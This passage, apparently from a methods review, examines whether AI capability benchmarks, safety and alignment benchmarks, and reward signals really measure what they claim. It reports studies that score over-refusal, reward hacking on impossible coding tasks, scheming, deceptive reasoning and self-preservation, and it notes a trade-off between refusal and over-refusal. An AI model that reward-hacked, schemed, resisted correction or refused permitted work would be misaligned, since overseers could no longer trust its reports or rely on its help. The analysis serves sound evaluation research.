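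Haznitrama and colleagues came closer to the original design. They adapted three neuropsychological tests for language models: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes without repeating oneself, and noticing when a sorting rule has changed. They paired each with an existing benchmark meant to test the same ability. The correlations were 0.87 for patterns, 0.43 for searching and 0.24 for changing rules. Only the first was significant, and it was based on six models, while the other two were based on ten. The three tests together correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. There is some support for the claim that the pattern test measures a distinct ability, because its scores were nearly unrelated to that average (0.09) when the patterns were presented as images. There is very little support for the same claim about the other two tests.

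Their data also show how much the format can matter. On the same written patterns, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% right when choosing from eight options and 38.5% when writing the answer, while GPT-5 went from 54% to 60.5%. Claude's 2-point lead became a 22-point deficit. All three tests exist in text and image versions, so running them on many more models would give a proper grid of three traits and two methods. The equivalent for ordinary benchmarks would be to set the same mathematics, law and programming problems as multiple choice, as open questions and as tasks with tools, then check whether the scores group by subject or by format.

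## Testing safety and alignment evaluations

Safety and alignment evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests, stays honest under pressure or accepts correction. Researchers disagree about what these scores have in common. Some have found that benchmarks for the same quality hardly agree, others have found two or three dimensions, and one pair of researchers has found a single general factor like the one in capability scores.

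### Benchmarks that share a label

Desai and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. The benchmarks had labels such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median model and four on which output format distorted the rankings, then correlated the models' rankings on the other 48.

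Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated more strongly with each other than safety benchmarks with the same label did, by 0.29 on average. Many pairs of refusal, bias or safety-detection benchmarks correlated at about zero or below, and so lacked convergent validity. The capability benchmarks showed convergent validity but not discriminant validity, because those with different labels correlated as strongly as those with the same label when summarization was excluded. This weakens the support for the capability labels.

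Low agreement doesn't prove that any one benchmark is bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviors. Several of the bias benchmarks score gender and race separately, so they form a multitrait-multimethod grid with the two kinds of bias as traits and the benchmarks as methods. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlated 0.72 higher, on average, than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. No correlation can exceed 1, so the average same-trait correlation across benchmarks was at most 0.28. These results fall far short of Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, and a model's rank on gender bias depends mostly on which benchmark measured it.

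Some benchmarks may also measure a different quality from the one they are named for. In one item from the bias benchmark BBQ, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ was still the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release materials for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

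They claim that sharing an LLM judge makes two benchmarks more similar than sharing a concept does. When they predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from both kinds of similarity, the coefficients were 0.526 for judge scoring and −0.058 for concept. But this analysis covered only reasoning, comprehension and refusal. LLM judges produced all but one of the refusal scores and none of the reasoning or comprehension scores, so whether a benchmark was scored by a judge was almost the same variable as whether it tested refusal.

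The exception was a multiple-choice refusal test, which grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests. This may be a method effect, but it is only one benchmark, and picking the safer option is arguably a different task from refusing a request. Desai and colleagues also rescored four benchmarks with a second LLM judge, and their main results barely changed, though the two judges may have similar biases.

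### More than one dimension

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and analyzed the structure of the scores for the 134 with complete data. Item response theory estimates a model's standing from the particular items it passes, instead of simply counting passes. In the version they used, the probability that a model passes item $j$ is

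$$P_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's standing on the benchmark, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates models. This gave each model eight estimates, one per benchmark, which they then factor-analyzed.

A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69% with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77% with a CFI of 0.97. Parallel analysis kept two or three factors depending on the version, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues firmly conclude only that there are at least two. Their three factors are listed below, along with how each group of benchmarks was scored.

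| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | LLM judges, one of them fine-tuned |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model; classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal by giving models harmless requests that look harmful, and models score higher for answering them. Its scores correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with those on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, where models score higher for refusing harmful requests. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

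The scoring column suggests that the factors may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues classify five of the eight benchmarks as tests of refusing harmful requests, yet these five are spread over all three factors, which match the scoring methods exactly. AdvBench groups with the only other benchmark that uses string matching, rather than with HarmBench as expected. If string matching misses refusals in unusual words, the same models would lose marks on both. Only one in 210 random groupings of the same sizes would match the scoring methods exactly, but putting a similarity model and a classifier in one category was a choice made after seeing the result. Scoring probably doesn't explain everything, since the refusal and contextual-harm factors still correlate at 0.65.

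A single benchmark can also contain several dimensions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of the five could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests, but on three of them the 81 models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, so the scores barely distinguished the models. Only HarmBench scores, with a 67% pass rate, varied enough to analyze.

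Stewart and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted responses held out from fitting. The best one-dimensional model gave the actual outcomes an average probability (geometric mean) of 72%. A model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text reached 77%. The direct and contextual dimensions correlated at 0.79, but the copyright dimension correlated with each of them at 0.60 or less. These lower correlations are unsurprising, because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends heavily on whether it has memorized that text. Without the copyright items, adding a second dimension raised the average probability only from 75% to 76%. This small gain appeared in all five random splits of the data, but most of the departure from a single dimension seems to come from copyright.

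Merging these dimensions also affected comparisons between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall refusal ability performed differently on 13 items. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each dimension, only one such item remained. Part of this drop may be an artifact, because the ability estimates for each dimension are based on the same items that they help to test.

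### A general factor

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, reached the opposite conclusion with 24 models and 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors. Most benchmarks test models with one question at a time, but these scenarios pressure models over several turns, for instance through a user who claims expertise and insists that a sound criticism is wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary behavior).

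The average correlation between behaviors was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. Only the first passed parallel analysis, with an eigenvalue of 22.28 against a threshold of 5.34. The individual loadings are uncertain because there were more behaviors than models, but a first eigenvalue this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

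Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden suggest that it may conflict with general alignment. With only 24 models, however, a correlation of that size has a 95% interval from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the data don't show whether the relationship is positive or negative.

Capability explains part of the general factor. Across the 19 models that had both scores, the factor correlated at 0.72 with Epoch AI's capability index. This corresponds to 52% of the variance in factor scores, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 78%. If capability affects the behaviors only through the general factor, the behaviors would still correlate at about 0.36 on average among equally capable models, which is enough for a substantial common dimension.

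*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker shared structure across 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations of deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), sycophancy and other behaviors. The average correlation was 0.107, which is far below 0.54 but higher than chance (randomly shuffled scores gave between −0.019 and 0.029). The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% for shuffled scores.

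Some evaluations meant to measure the same trait agreed strongly, including two of sycophancy, but two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not. When Jagadeesh and colleagues predicted each evaluation from the first component of the others, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.288 on average. After they adjusted for capability, the average correlation fell to 0.165. These results support some common tendency across evaluations but not a strong general factor of alignment.

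### Do safety scores repeat capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, which would let a developer present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. TruthfulQA was one such benchmark, according to Petrova and Burden, but more capable models did worse on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that tempt players to behave unethically.

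In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability as the average score on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Across the same 20 models from 2024 and 2025, capability correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The difference between these correlations was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.48.

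The negative correlation was less stable than that interval suggests. Among 19 models that Wang and colleagues added later, capability and avoiding misbehavior correlated at +0.07, and across all 40 models with usable scores the correlation was −0.16. They didn't repeat the customer-service tasks on the new models, so they showed the contrast between +0.60 and −0.41 only in the original set.

The direction of such correlations depends partly on how a benchmark treats incompetence. AgentHarm gives an AI agent harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models with complete data, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, was rated safest, with a score of 0.89. On another benchmark, R-Judge, the same model judged only 4% of harmless agent records to be harmless, the lowest figure of the 18. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers,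 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. A low WMDP score can therefore mean either that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it won't share it.

A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend on the summary statistic used. R-Judge's usual score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with how often its "unsafe" verdicts are right. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of harmless records judged harmless correlated at only 0.16, although both come from the same verdicts. F1 is also a poor measure here because a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

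Wang and colleagues were also right to distrust small samples. Across seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Their best evidence of convergence was the correlation between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with forbidden requests designed to get around their safeguards. The correlation was 0.72 after adjustment for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled developers. It was still 0.67 when they replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini. Harmful compliance therefore seems fairly consistent across these two tests, even though agent-safety benchmarks as a group don't rank models alike.

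### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Tests | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 48 benchmarks | Different methods | Weak agreement within safety labels |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 benchmarks | Different methods | At least two factors |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | 398 items of one benchmark | The same two LLM judges | More than one dimension |
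| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 behaviors | One LLM judge | One factor, 60.2% of variance |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 13 | 33 evaluations | Different methods | Weak shared structure, 28.2% of variance |

**Score direction.** Researchers can orient over-refusal scores so that a high value means either desirable behavior or strictness. Reversing a score reverses the sign of its correlations with other scores. The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18 when high scores mean desirable behavior and 0.78 when they mean strictness. Cronbach's alpha for the three is −0.84 in the first case and 0.91 in the second.

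But reversing scores can't change the number of dimensions. If $R$ is the correlation matrix and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with −1 for each reversed score and 1 for the rest, the new matrix is $SRS$. Since $S$ is its own inverse, $SRS$ has the same eigenvalues as $R$. The first component of these three benchmarks explains about 85% of the variance whether or not any scores are reversed. Reversal therefore can't explain why one study found a dominant factor and another found several.

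It does affect average correlations, which makes two of the studies look more alike. When high scores mean desirable behavior, the eight benchmarks in the item response study correlate at 0.10 on average, close to the 0.107 for the 33 OpenAI evaluations. It also explains how the average correlation can be only 0.107 when the first component explains 28.2% of the variance. If every correlation were 0.107, the first component would explain only about 13%. Some of the excess is chance, and the rest must come from clusters of evaluations or from evaluations that load in opposite directions.

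**Choice of models.** Testing a wide range of models strengthens a general factor, as it did for capability benchmarks. Petrova and Burden's models came from nine developers, and their overall scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66. In a rough calculation from the published scores, the difference between closed and open-weight models accounts for nearly half of the variance. If leading developers put more work into every aspect of safety, all 37 behaviors will correlate even if nothing inside the models connects them, a possibility Petrova and Burden acknowledge.

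The 13 OpenAI models probably vary much less. Versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini appear in both studies and differed by only 0.25 points in Petrova and Burden's results. If general alignment varied about a third as much among the OpenAI models, and differences specific to each behavior stayed the same size, an average correlation of 0.54 would fall to about 0.11. The choice of models could therefore explain the whole gap between these two studies. But it can't explain the other results, because Desai and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used models of very different sizes from many developers.

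Using one judge for every behavior could explain Petrova and Burden's results, but probably not through an ordinary halo effect. Each scenario tests one behavior, so an impression the judge forms in one conversation can't spread directly to the scores for the other 36 behaviors. A judge with a lasting preference for some models' style would raise their scores on every behavior, regardless of the number of scenarios.

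Petrova and Burden had people rate 50 scenarios, and the average human score correlated with the judge's at 0.84. The judge and the raters agreed much less on which specific failures had occurred, with an F1 of 0.11. This comparison supports the judge's overall scores but can't show whether human ratings of different behaviors would correlate with one another as strongly as the judge's do. Petrova and Burden also report negligible favoritism by Claude towards other Claude models, which makes one obvious form of bias less likely.

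The HELM Safety audit shows that shared judges don't always produce a single dimension. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B judged every HarmBench item, yet the copyright items separated from the rest. The audit compared items within only one benchmark, though, and copyright is an unusually distinct subject.

A model that tends to refuse requests could score higher on many behaviors at once. Petrova and Burden's scenarios include malicious system prompts, requests for private information and attempts to get around safeguards, and a cautious model can do well on many of these by refusing. Their top mark requires a response to be helpful as well as appropriate, which should limit this advantage. But over-refusal is not one of their six categories, and a benchmark without harmless requests can't show whether a model refuses out of good judgment or refuses too readily.

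The studies that measured over-refusal separately found a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In the 56-benchmark study, refusal and over-refusal scores correlated at −0.42, with both scored so that higher was better. The correlation was −0.51 for models released before October 2024 and −0.30 for later ones. Newer models may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but each group contained fewer than 30 models.

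The best current explanation combines several of these causes. Evaluating a broad range of models with tests that mostly reward caution could account for much of the 60.2% factor, and the shared judge may have added to it. The different dimensions found elsewhere partly reflect over-refusal and partly, it seems, differences in scoring. A real common disposition towards good behavior is still possible, but correlations across existing models are only weak evidence for it.

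### Training one quality and testing others

Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran an experiment that provides more direct evidence about whether there is a common cause. They generated conversations in 12 domains to train 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, with criteria for a good response in each case. They trained one model with these conversations as 5% of its reinforcement learning data, and a baseline model on standard data only, using the same amount of computation.

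Training raised the average score on new conversations testing seven of the traits from 0.406 to 0.607. The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, by 9.1 percentage points on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Three further training runs tested possible explanations:

- A model trained only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. On impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400.
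- A model trained without the health and science conversations still improved on health evaluations.
- A model trained on the original conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness showed no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations. Training for the beneficial traits significantly improved seven of them.

The gains therefore came from the new reward and not just the new conversations. This is consistent with the weak correlations across existing models. An exercise program can improve both strength and sleep even if stronger people don't generally sleep better.

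The gains may still have spread across evaluations because of a shared scoring method. If LLM judges scored both the training responses and many of the evaluations, the model could have learned a careful, transparent style that such judges score highly. The helpfulness run can't rule this out, because it changed what the reward favored. The drop in reward hacking is better evidence of changed behavior, since tone should have little effect on whether the model cheats in its code.

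The trained model also improved on capability tests, from 23.4% to 30.5% on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as evidence that alignment training did not harm capability. But the model's greater general capability may also have helped it on some of the alignment evaluations. Their error bars cover variation among test samples, not among repeated training runs, so part of the difference could also be due to chance variation in training.

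Refusals account for more of the improvement than the headline figures show. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only cases in which neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tested the traits the model was trained on, and their average gain was 0.199. The other 13 had an average gain of 0.061, with wide variation between evaluations.

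| Evaluation | Refusal rate, baseline | Refusal rate, trained | Gain when neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Avoiding emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Avoiding deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Following OpenAI's behavior rules | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Avoiding scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
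| Avoiding deception in the model's reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

For scheming and deception in reasoning, there was almost no gain in the cases where both models answered. Refusal may well be the right response in some cases, but it is not evidence that the model became more honest when it answered. The coding result is much stronger because the improvement was large and refusals became rarer.

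The gains were also smaller on realistic prompts. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real conversations with OpenAI's products, and the average gain on these was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. The trained model still did better on 14 of the 16, so the improvement extends beyond artificial tests. The results support some common cause, but its effect on ordinary use is probably smaller than the overall average gain of 9.1 points.

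### What a crossed design could settle

The role of scoring would be the easiest to test because it requires no new model responses. Researchers could have one LLM judge, one string-matching program and a panel of people each score the same responses from all eight benchmarks in the item response study. If AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer load on the same factor as HarmBench under a common scorer, differences in scoring created much of the three-factor structure. If they still load on different factors from HarmBench, the benchmarks probably require different behaviors.

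To test Petrova and Burden's general factor, researchers should use a different scorer for each side of a correlation, such as correlating human ratings of honesty with an LLM judge's ratings of safety, and vice versa. If the average correlation stays near 0.54 after allowing for noise in the human ratings, it can't come from one judge's preferences. People and LLM judges may share preferences, so researchers should also include behaviors with verifiable outcomes, such as leaking a file or altering a test.

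Separating caution from judgment requires new prompts that pair each harmful request with a harmless one in similar wording. Evaluators should report the two scores separately. A model that only refuses more will score better on the harmful requests and worse on the harmless ones, while a model with better judgment can improve on both. Correlations can't determine how to weigh a wrongly refused request against a wrongly answered one, because that is a choice about values.

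A crossed design would not by itself show why models from some developers do well on everything. Researchers could repeat the analysis within each developer's models, but few developers have released enough models for that. Training experiments are a better test if researchers repeat the runs and rescore answers from both the trained model and its baseline using methods that were not part of the reward. If the gains persist under those methods, that would point to a change in behavior. Gains that appear only under LLM judges similar to the model's grader would mean that it had mostly learned to score well with that grader.

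## Testing reward signals before training on them

A single training run can use many rewards at once. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes about two dozen named rewards used to train a model for legal, tax and journalistic work. LLM judges supplied about two-thirds of them, including completeness, relevance, factuality and style. Automatic checks, such as one for invented citations, supplied the rest. Different tasks use different rewards, but the training algorithm needs one number for each answer.

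Some developers instead use one reward model with a separate output, or head, for each attribute. The heads all use the same internal representation of the answer, so their scores are more like several marks from one judge than marks from different judges. Other developers use a rubric. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge checks each criterion in a separate request, and the reward combines the weights of the criteria the answer meets.

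*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) treats all the criteria in a rubric as indicators of a single quality and estimates that quality from the pattern of passes and failures. If this assumption holds, high correlations between criteria are desirable and a judge can skip some of them. Judging only half of the criteria kept the average score across four datasets within 0.1 points of full judging. The assumption is reasonable for a rubric that lists ten facts a good answer should mention, but less reasonable for one that includes safety, because a safety failure would count as just one more sign of lower quality. Developers need to decide which criteria should measure separate qualities before they test whether those criteria do.

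### HelpSteer2 and its five attributes

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset from Nvidia, is the standard example of multi-attribute data. About 1,000 annotators rated 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. At least three people rated each answer, and the published rating is the average of the three ratings that agreed most. The reward models trained on these ratings have five heads, one per attribute.

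The table shows their correlations alongside reliabilities from *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how reward models select training data. The last column divides each correlation by its ceiling under the attenuation rule.

| Attribute | Meaning | Reliability of one rater | Correlation with helpfulness | With noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | 0.62 | | |
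| Correctness | All the relevant facts, no errors | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| Coherence | Consistent and clear expression | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Complexity | Expertise needed to write it | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

These correlations cover only four of the ten pairs of attributes, but they show that two of the five rewards are nearly the same. Correctness alone accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness, so a reward that adds the two counts nearly the same judgment twice. The dataset's predecessor, introduced by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) in *HelpSteer*, had the same problem. Correctness explained 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness by itself, and adding the other three attributes raised this only to 73.0%, which the paper presents as a comprehensive account of what makes an answer helpful.

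Coherence looks much more separate, but its ratings are very noisy. If one person rates helpfulness and another rates coherence, the two ratings can't correlate above $\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.26} = 0.40$, so a correlation of 0.40 would mean that the two attributes overlap completely.

The published ratings have a higher ceiling because they are averages. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters, each with reliability $r$:

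$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With three raters, the reliabilities are 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.51 for coherence, which limits the observable correlation between them to 0.65. The observed correlation of 0.50 is 76% of that maximum, so the two attributes may overlap far more than they appear to.

A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the corrected value of 1.13 for correctness means that the annotators' errors were not independent. The same people rated both attributes, so someone who liked an answer too much probably marked it up on both. Even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality, the errors in the two averages would have to correlate at about 0.66 to produce the observed 0.94. The estimate for coherence may be too high for the same reason. In the original HelpSteer, where one person rated each answer, helpfulness and coherence correlated at 0.63, well above the ceiling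 of 0.40. That ceiling is only a rough guide, because it comes from the later dataset's annotators.

These calculations also depend on the definition of reliability. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give three values for a single rating of helpfulness: 0.48 across all raters, 0.62 for one annotator against the others, and 0.78 among the three ratings kept for each answer. The last is too high because the dataset kept the ratings that agreed most. The main conclusion about correctness still holds, because the dataset's own agreement figures after filtering, 0.79 for both attributes, raise the ceiling for averages to 0.92, which is below the observed 0.94. For coherence, the same figures lower the corrected correlation to about 0.62.

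Correlating one annotator's helpfulness ratings with another's coherence ratings would remove most of the shared errors and leave only the noise to correct for.

### Low correlations as proof of independence

*Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (Miao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Similar, a reward model for agents that operate websites, phone apps and desktop computers. Similar rates each step an agent takes on helpfulness, odds of success, efficiency, task relevance and coherence. The correlations between these dimensions are all below 0.47, which the paper presents as proof that the rewards are independent.

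Even at face value, a correlation just under 0.47 means the dimensions are not independent. Miao and colleagues also report no reliabilities for the scores. If two scores each had a reliability of 0.47 and their errors were independent, they could correlate at most 0.47, even if the dimensions were identical.

The odds-of-success score, which is the share of simulated continuations of a step that complete the task, very likely contains some noise. If the true odds averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each estimate used eight simulations, the score's reliability would be about 0.60. Task relevance and coherence are yes-or-no labels from GPT-4o, which also limits how strongly they can correlate. If 95% of steps were relevant and 70% coherent, the correlation between the two labels could not exceed 0.35, even if every irrelevant step was also incoherent.

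Other features of the design push the correlations up. Helpfulness, odds of success and efficiency all come from the same simulations, so a lucky set can improve all three. The 0.47 figure could therefore overstate the overlap between some dimensions and understate it between others.

The better evidence for separate dimensions comes from removing one dimension at a time. Without helpfulness, the agents' success rate fell by 2.3 percentage points on Android World and 4.3 on WebArena, two tests of everyday computer tasks. Without coherence, it fell by 0.3 and 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Helpfulness seems to add information that the other four scores lack, but there is little sign that coherence does.

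### Comparing answers with judge noise

A developer who uses an LLM judge can estimate its noise by asking it to score the same answers again. Chen and colleagues do this before training. They take a fixed set of prompts with several answers to each, have the judge score every answer several times, and compare two variances:

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{comp}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} - 1.$$

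Here $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ is the variance among repeated scores for one answer, and $\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}$ is the variance among different answers to one prompt when the judge scores each answer once. Because $\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}$ includes judge noise, subtracting $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ leaves $\sigma^2_{\text{comp}}$, the variance from stable differences between answers. If $\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}$ is 1.5 and $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.5, the squared ratio is 2. Its expected value is zero for a judge whose scores are random.

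The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can be converted into a reliability for answers to the same prompt, $\text{SNR}^2/(1+\text{SNR}^2)$. A ratio of 1 gives a reliability of 0.5. Two rewards that both have a ratio of 1 can't correlate above 0.5 within a prompt if their noise is independent, even if they measure the same thing. Developers who run this test can therefore use the same ratios to correct for noise in the correlations between their rewards.

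Chen and colleagues call the ratio an imperfect diagnostic but found that it predicted whether a reward would rise during training. They use it only to reject noisy set-ups, and rely on comparisons with human experts to check that a reward measures the right thing. These comparisons are essential because a judge that always gives extra credit for polished prose will have an excellent ratio on every criterion. The ratio is also calculated for one reward at a time, so it can't show that two rewards are duplicates. One way they improve efficiency is to have the judge make several related judgments in one request. The ratio can show whether this makes the scores noisier, but not whether it makes scores on different criteria more alike.

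### Why the prompt matters

In the training method that Chen and colleagues use, the model writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer's reward $r_i$ counts only relative to the others in its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The relevant question is therefore whether two rewards rank the answers to the same prompt differently.

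A correlation across a whole dataset can be misleading about whether two rewards give training different information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores on HelpSteer2, but about none of the variance in human helpfulness ratings of the same answers. The earlier formula for pooling answers from different systems also applies to prompts. If half of the variance of both rewards lies between prompts, an overall correlation of 0.45 can come from a correlation of 0.8 between prompt averages and 0.1 within prompts, or from 0 between prompt averages and 0.9 within prompts. The two rewards give training quite different information in the first case and are nearly duplicates in the second.

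Ratings of some attributes depend more on the prompt than on the answer. About 64% of the variance in HelpSteer2's human ratings of complexity lies between prompts, presumably because a question about tax law calls for a more expert answer than a request for a birthday message. Some of the between-prompt variance probably also comes from the annotators. The averaged complexity ratings have an estimated reliability of only 0.57, and the same people rated both answers to a prompt, so a rater who tends to give high complexity scores will raise both.

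An attribute can also have no effect on training because its scores hardly vary. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) explains that identical rewards give the algorithm no information about which answer to prefer. HelpSteer2's answers average 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so many groups of answers from a strong model would probably tie on it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), sparse rewards left only about 6.5% of groups with a useful difference in reward. A reward can therefore look distinct in a matrix built from varied systems but have no effect on the model in training.

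Differences in scores between prompts matter when developers use a reward model to filter training data, because they compare answers to different prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted a prompt-level average from each score, every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, but the average human rating of the best-scoring 30% of answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models. They also trained small reward models in different ways, and the version with the best accuracy within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%) selected answers that people rated 0.12 points lower. A developer who uses the same reward model for filtering and reinforcement learning should report both kinds of correlation.

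### What reward models represent

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal representations of reward models instead of their scores. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict human labels from the representation the model uses to compute its reward. The labels covered HelpSteer's five attributes and harmlessness. If a probe succeeds, the representation contains information about that attribute.

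Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences but struggle to capture several dimensions at once. On the test with two labels per attribute, the best reward model averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for an ordinary chat model of the same size.

Some of these accuracies probably reflect only how common each label is. Five reward models, with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, all scored 90.9% on complexity, and three scored 82.2% on verbosity. Such close agreement on 1,038 test answers is unlikely unless the probes gave nearly every answer the more common label. Before using these figures, it would help to compare them with the accuracy of always choosing that label.

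Even good accuracy on every attribute would not show that a model separates them. Helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.85 in HelpSteer, so a representation of general quality could support both probes. A better test would use only answers with a high label on one attribute and a low label on the other. Probes also show what information is available, which may differ from what affects the reward. To test that, researchers need to edit one attribute of an answer and see whether the score changes, as in the earlier tests of LLM judges.

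Some designs rely on attributes being related. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a head for overall preference and several attribute heads on one shared representation. It proves that a high overall score guarantees a minimum average score on the attributes, assuming that the attribute scores taken together correlate positively with overall preference. The assumption is reasonable for HelpSteer2, but the guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't protect any particular attribute. For example, if correctness falls by three points while four other attributes rise by one point each, the average still goes up.

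### A crossed matrix for rewards

No full multitrait-multimethod matrix for reward models seems to be available yet. Of the closest examples, HelpSteer2 has several traits and several human raters, but the published correlations don't separate the raters. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* has several traits and methods, but it tests models' self-reports, not rewards.

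*Expert-Guided Rubrics* checks its trained models with two judges that never see the training rubric, one of which comes from a different model family than the training judge. This is a sensible precaution, but each judge gives only one overall mark, so the study measures only one trait. The two judges disagreed on about 12% of items in each of the eight runs. The study takes this as evidence that they score independently, but two judges with the same bias and some random noise would also disagree at a steady rate.

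A matrix for rewards could use correctness, coherence and verbosity as its traits. Three methods would score every answer on all three:

- **Reward-model heads.** Each head gives one score.
- **An LLM judge from another model family.** It scores each attribute in a separate request and repeats the scoring once.
- **Two people.** They should be new annotators rating new prompts, because heads trained on HelpSteer2 have learned to reproduce the original annotators' ratings, probably including their halo.

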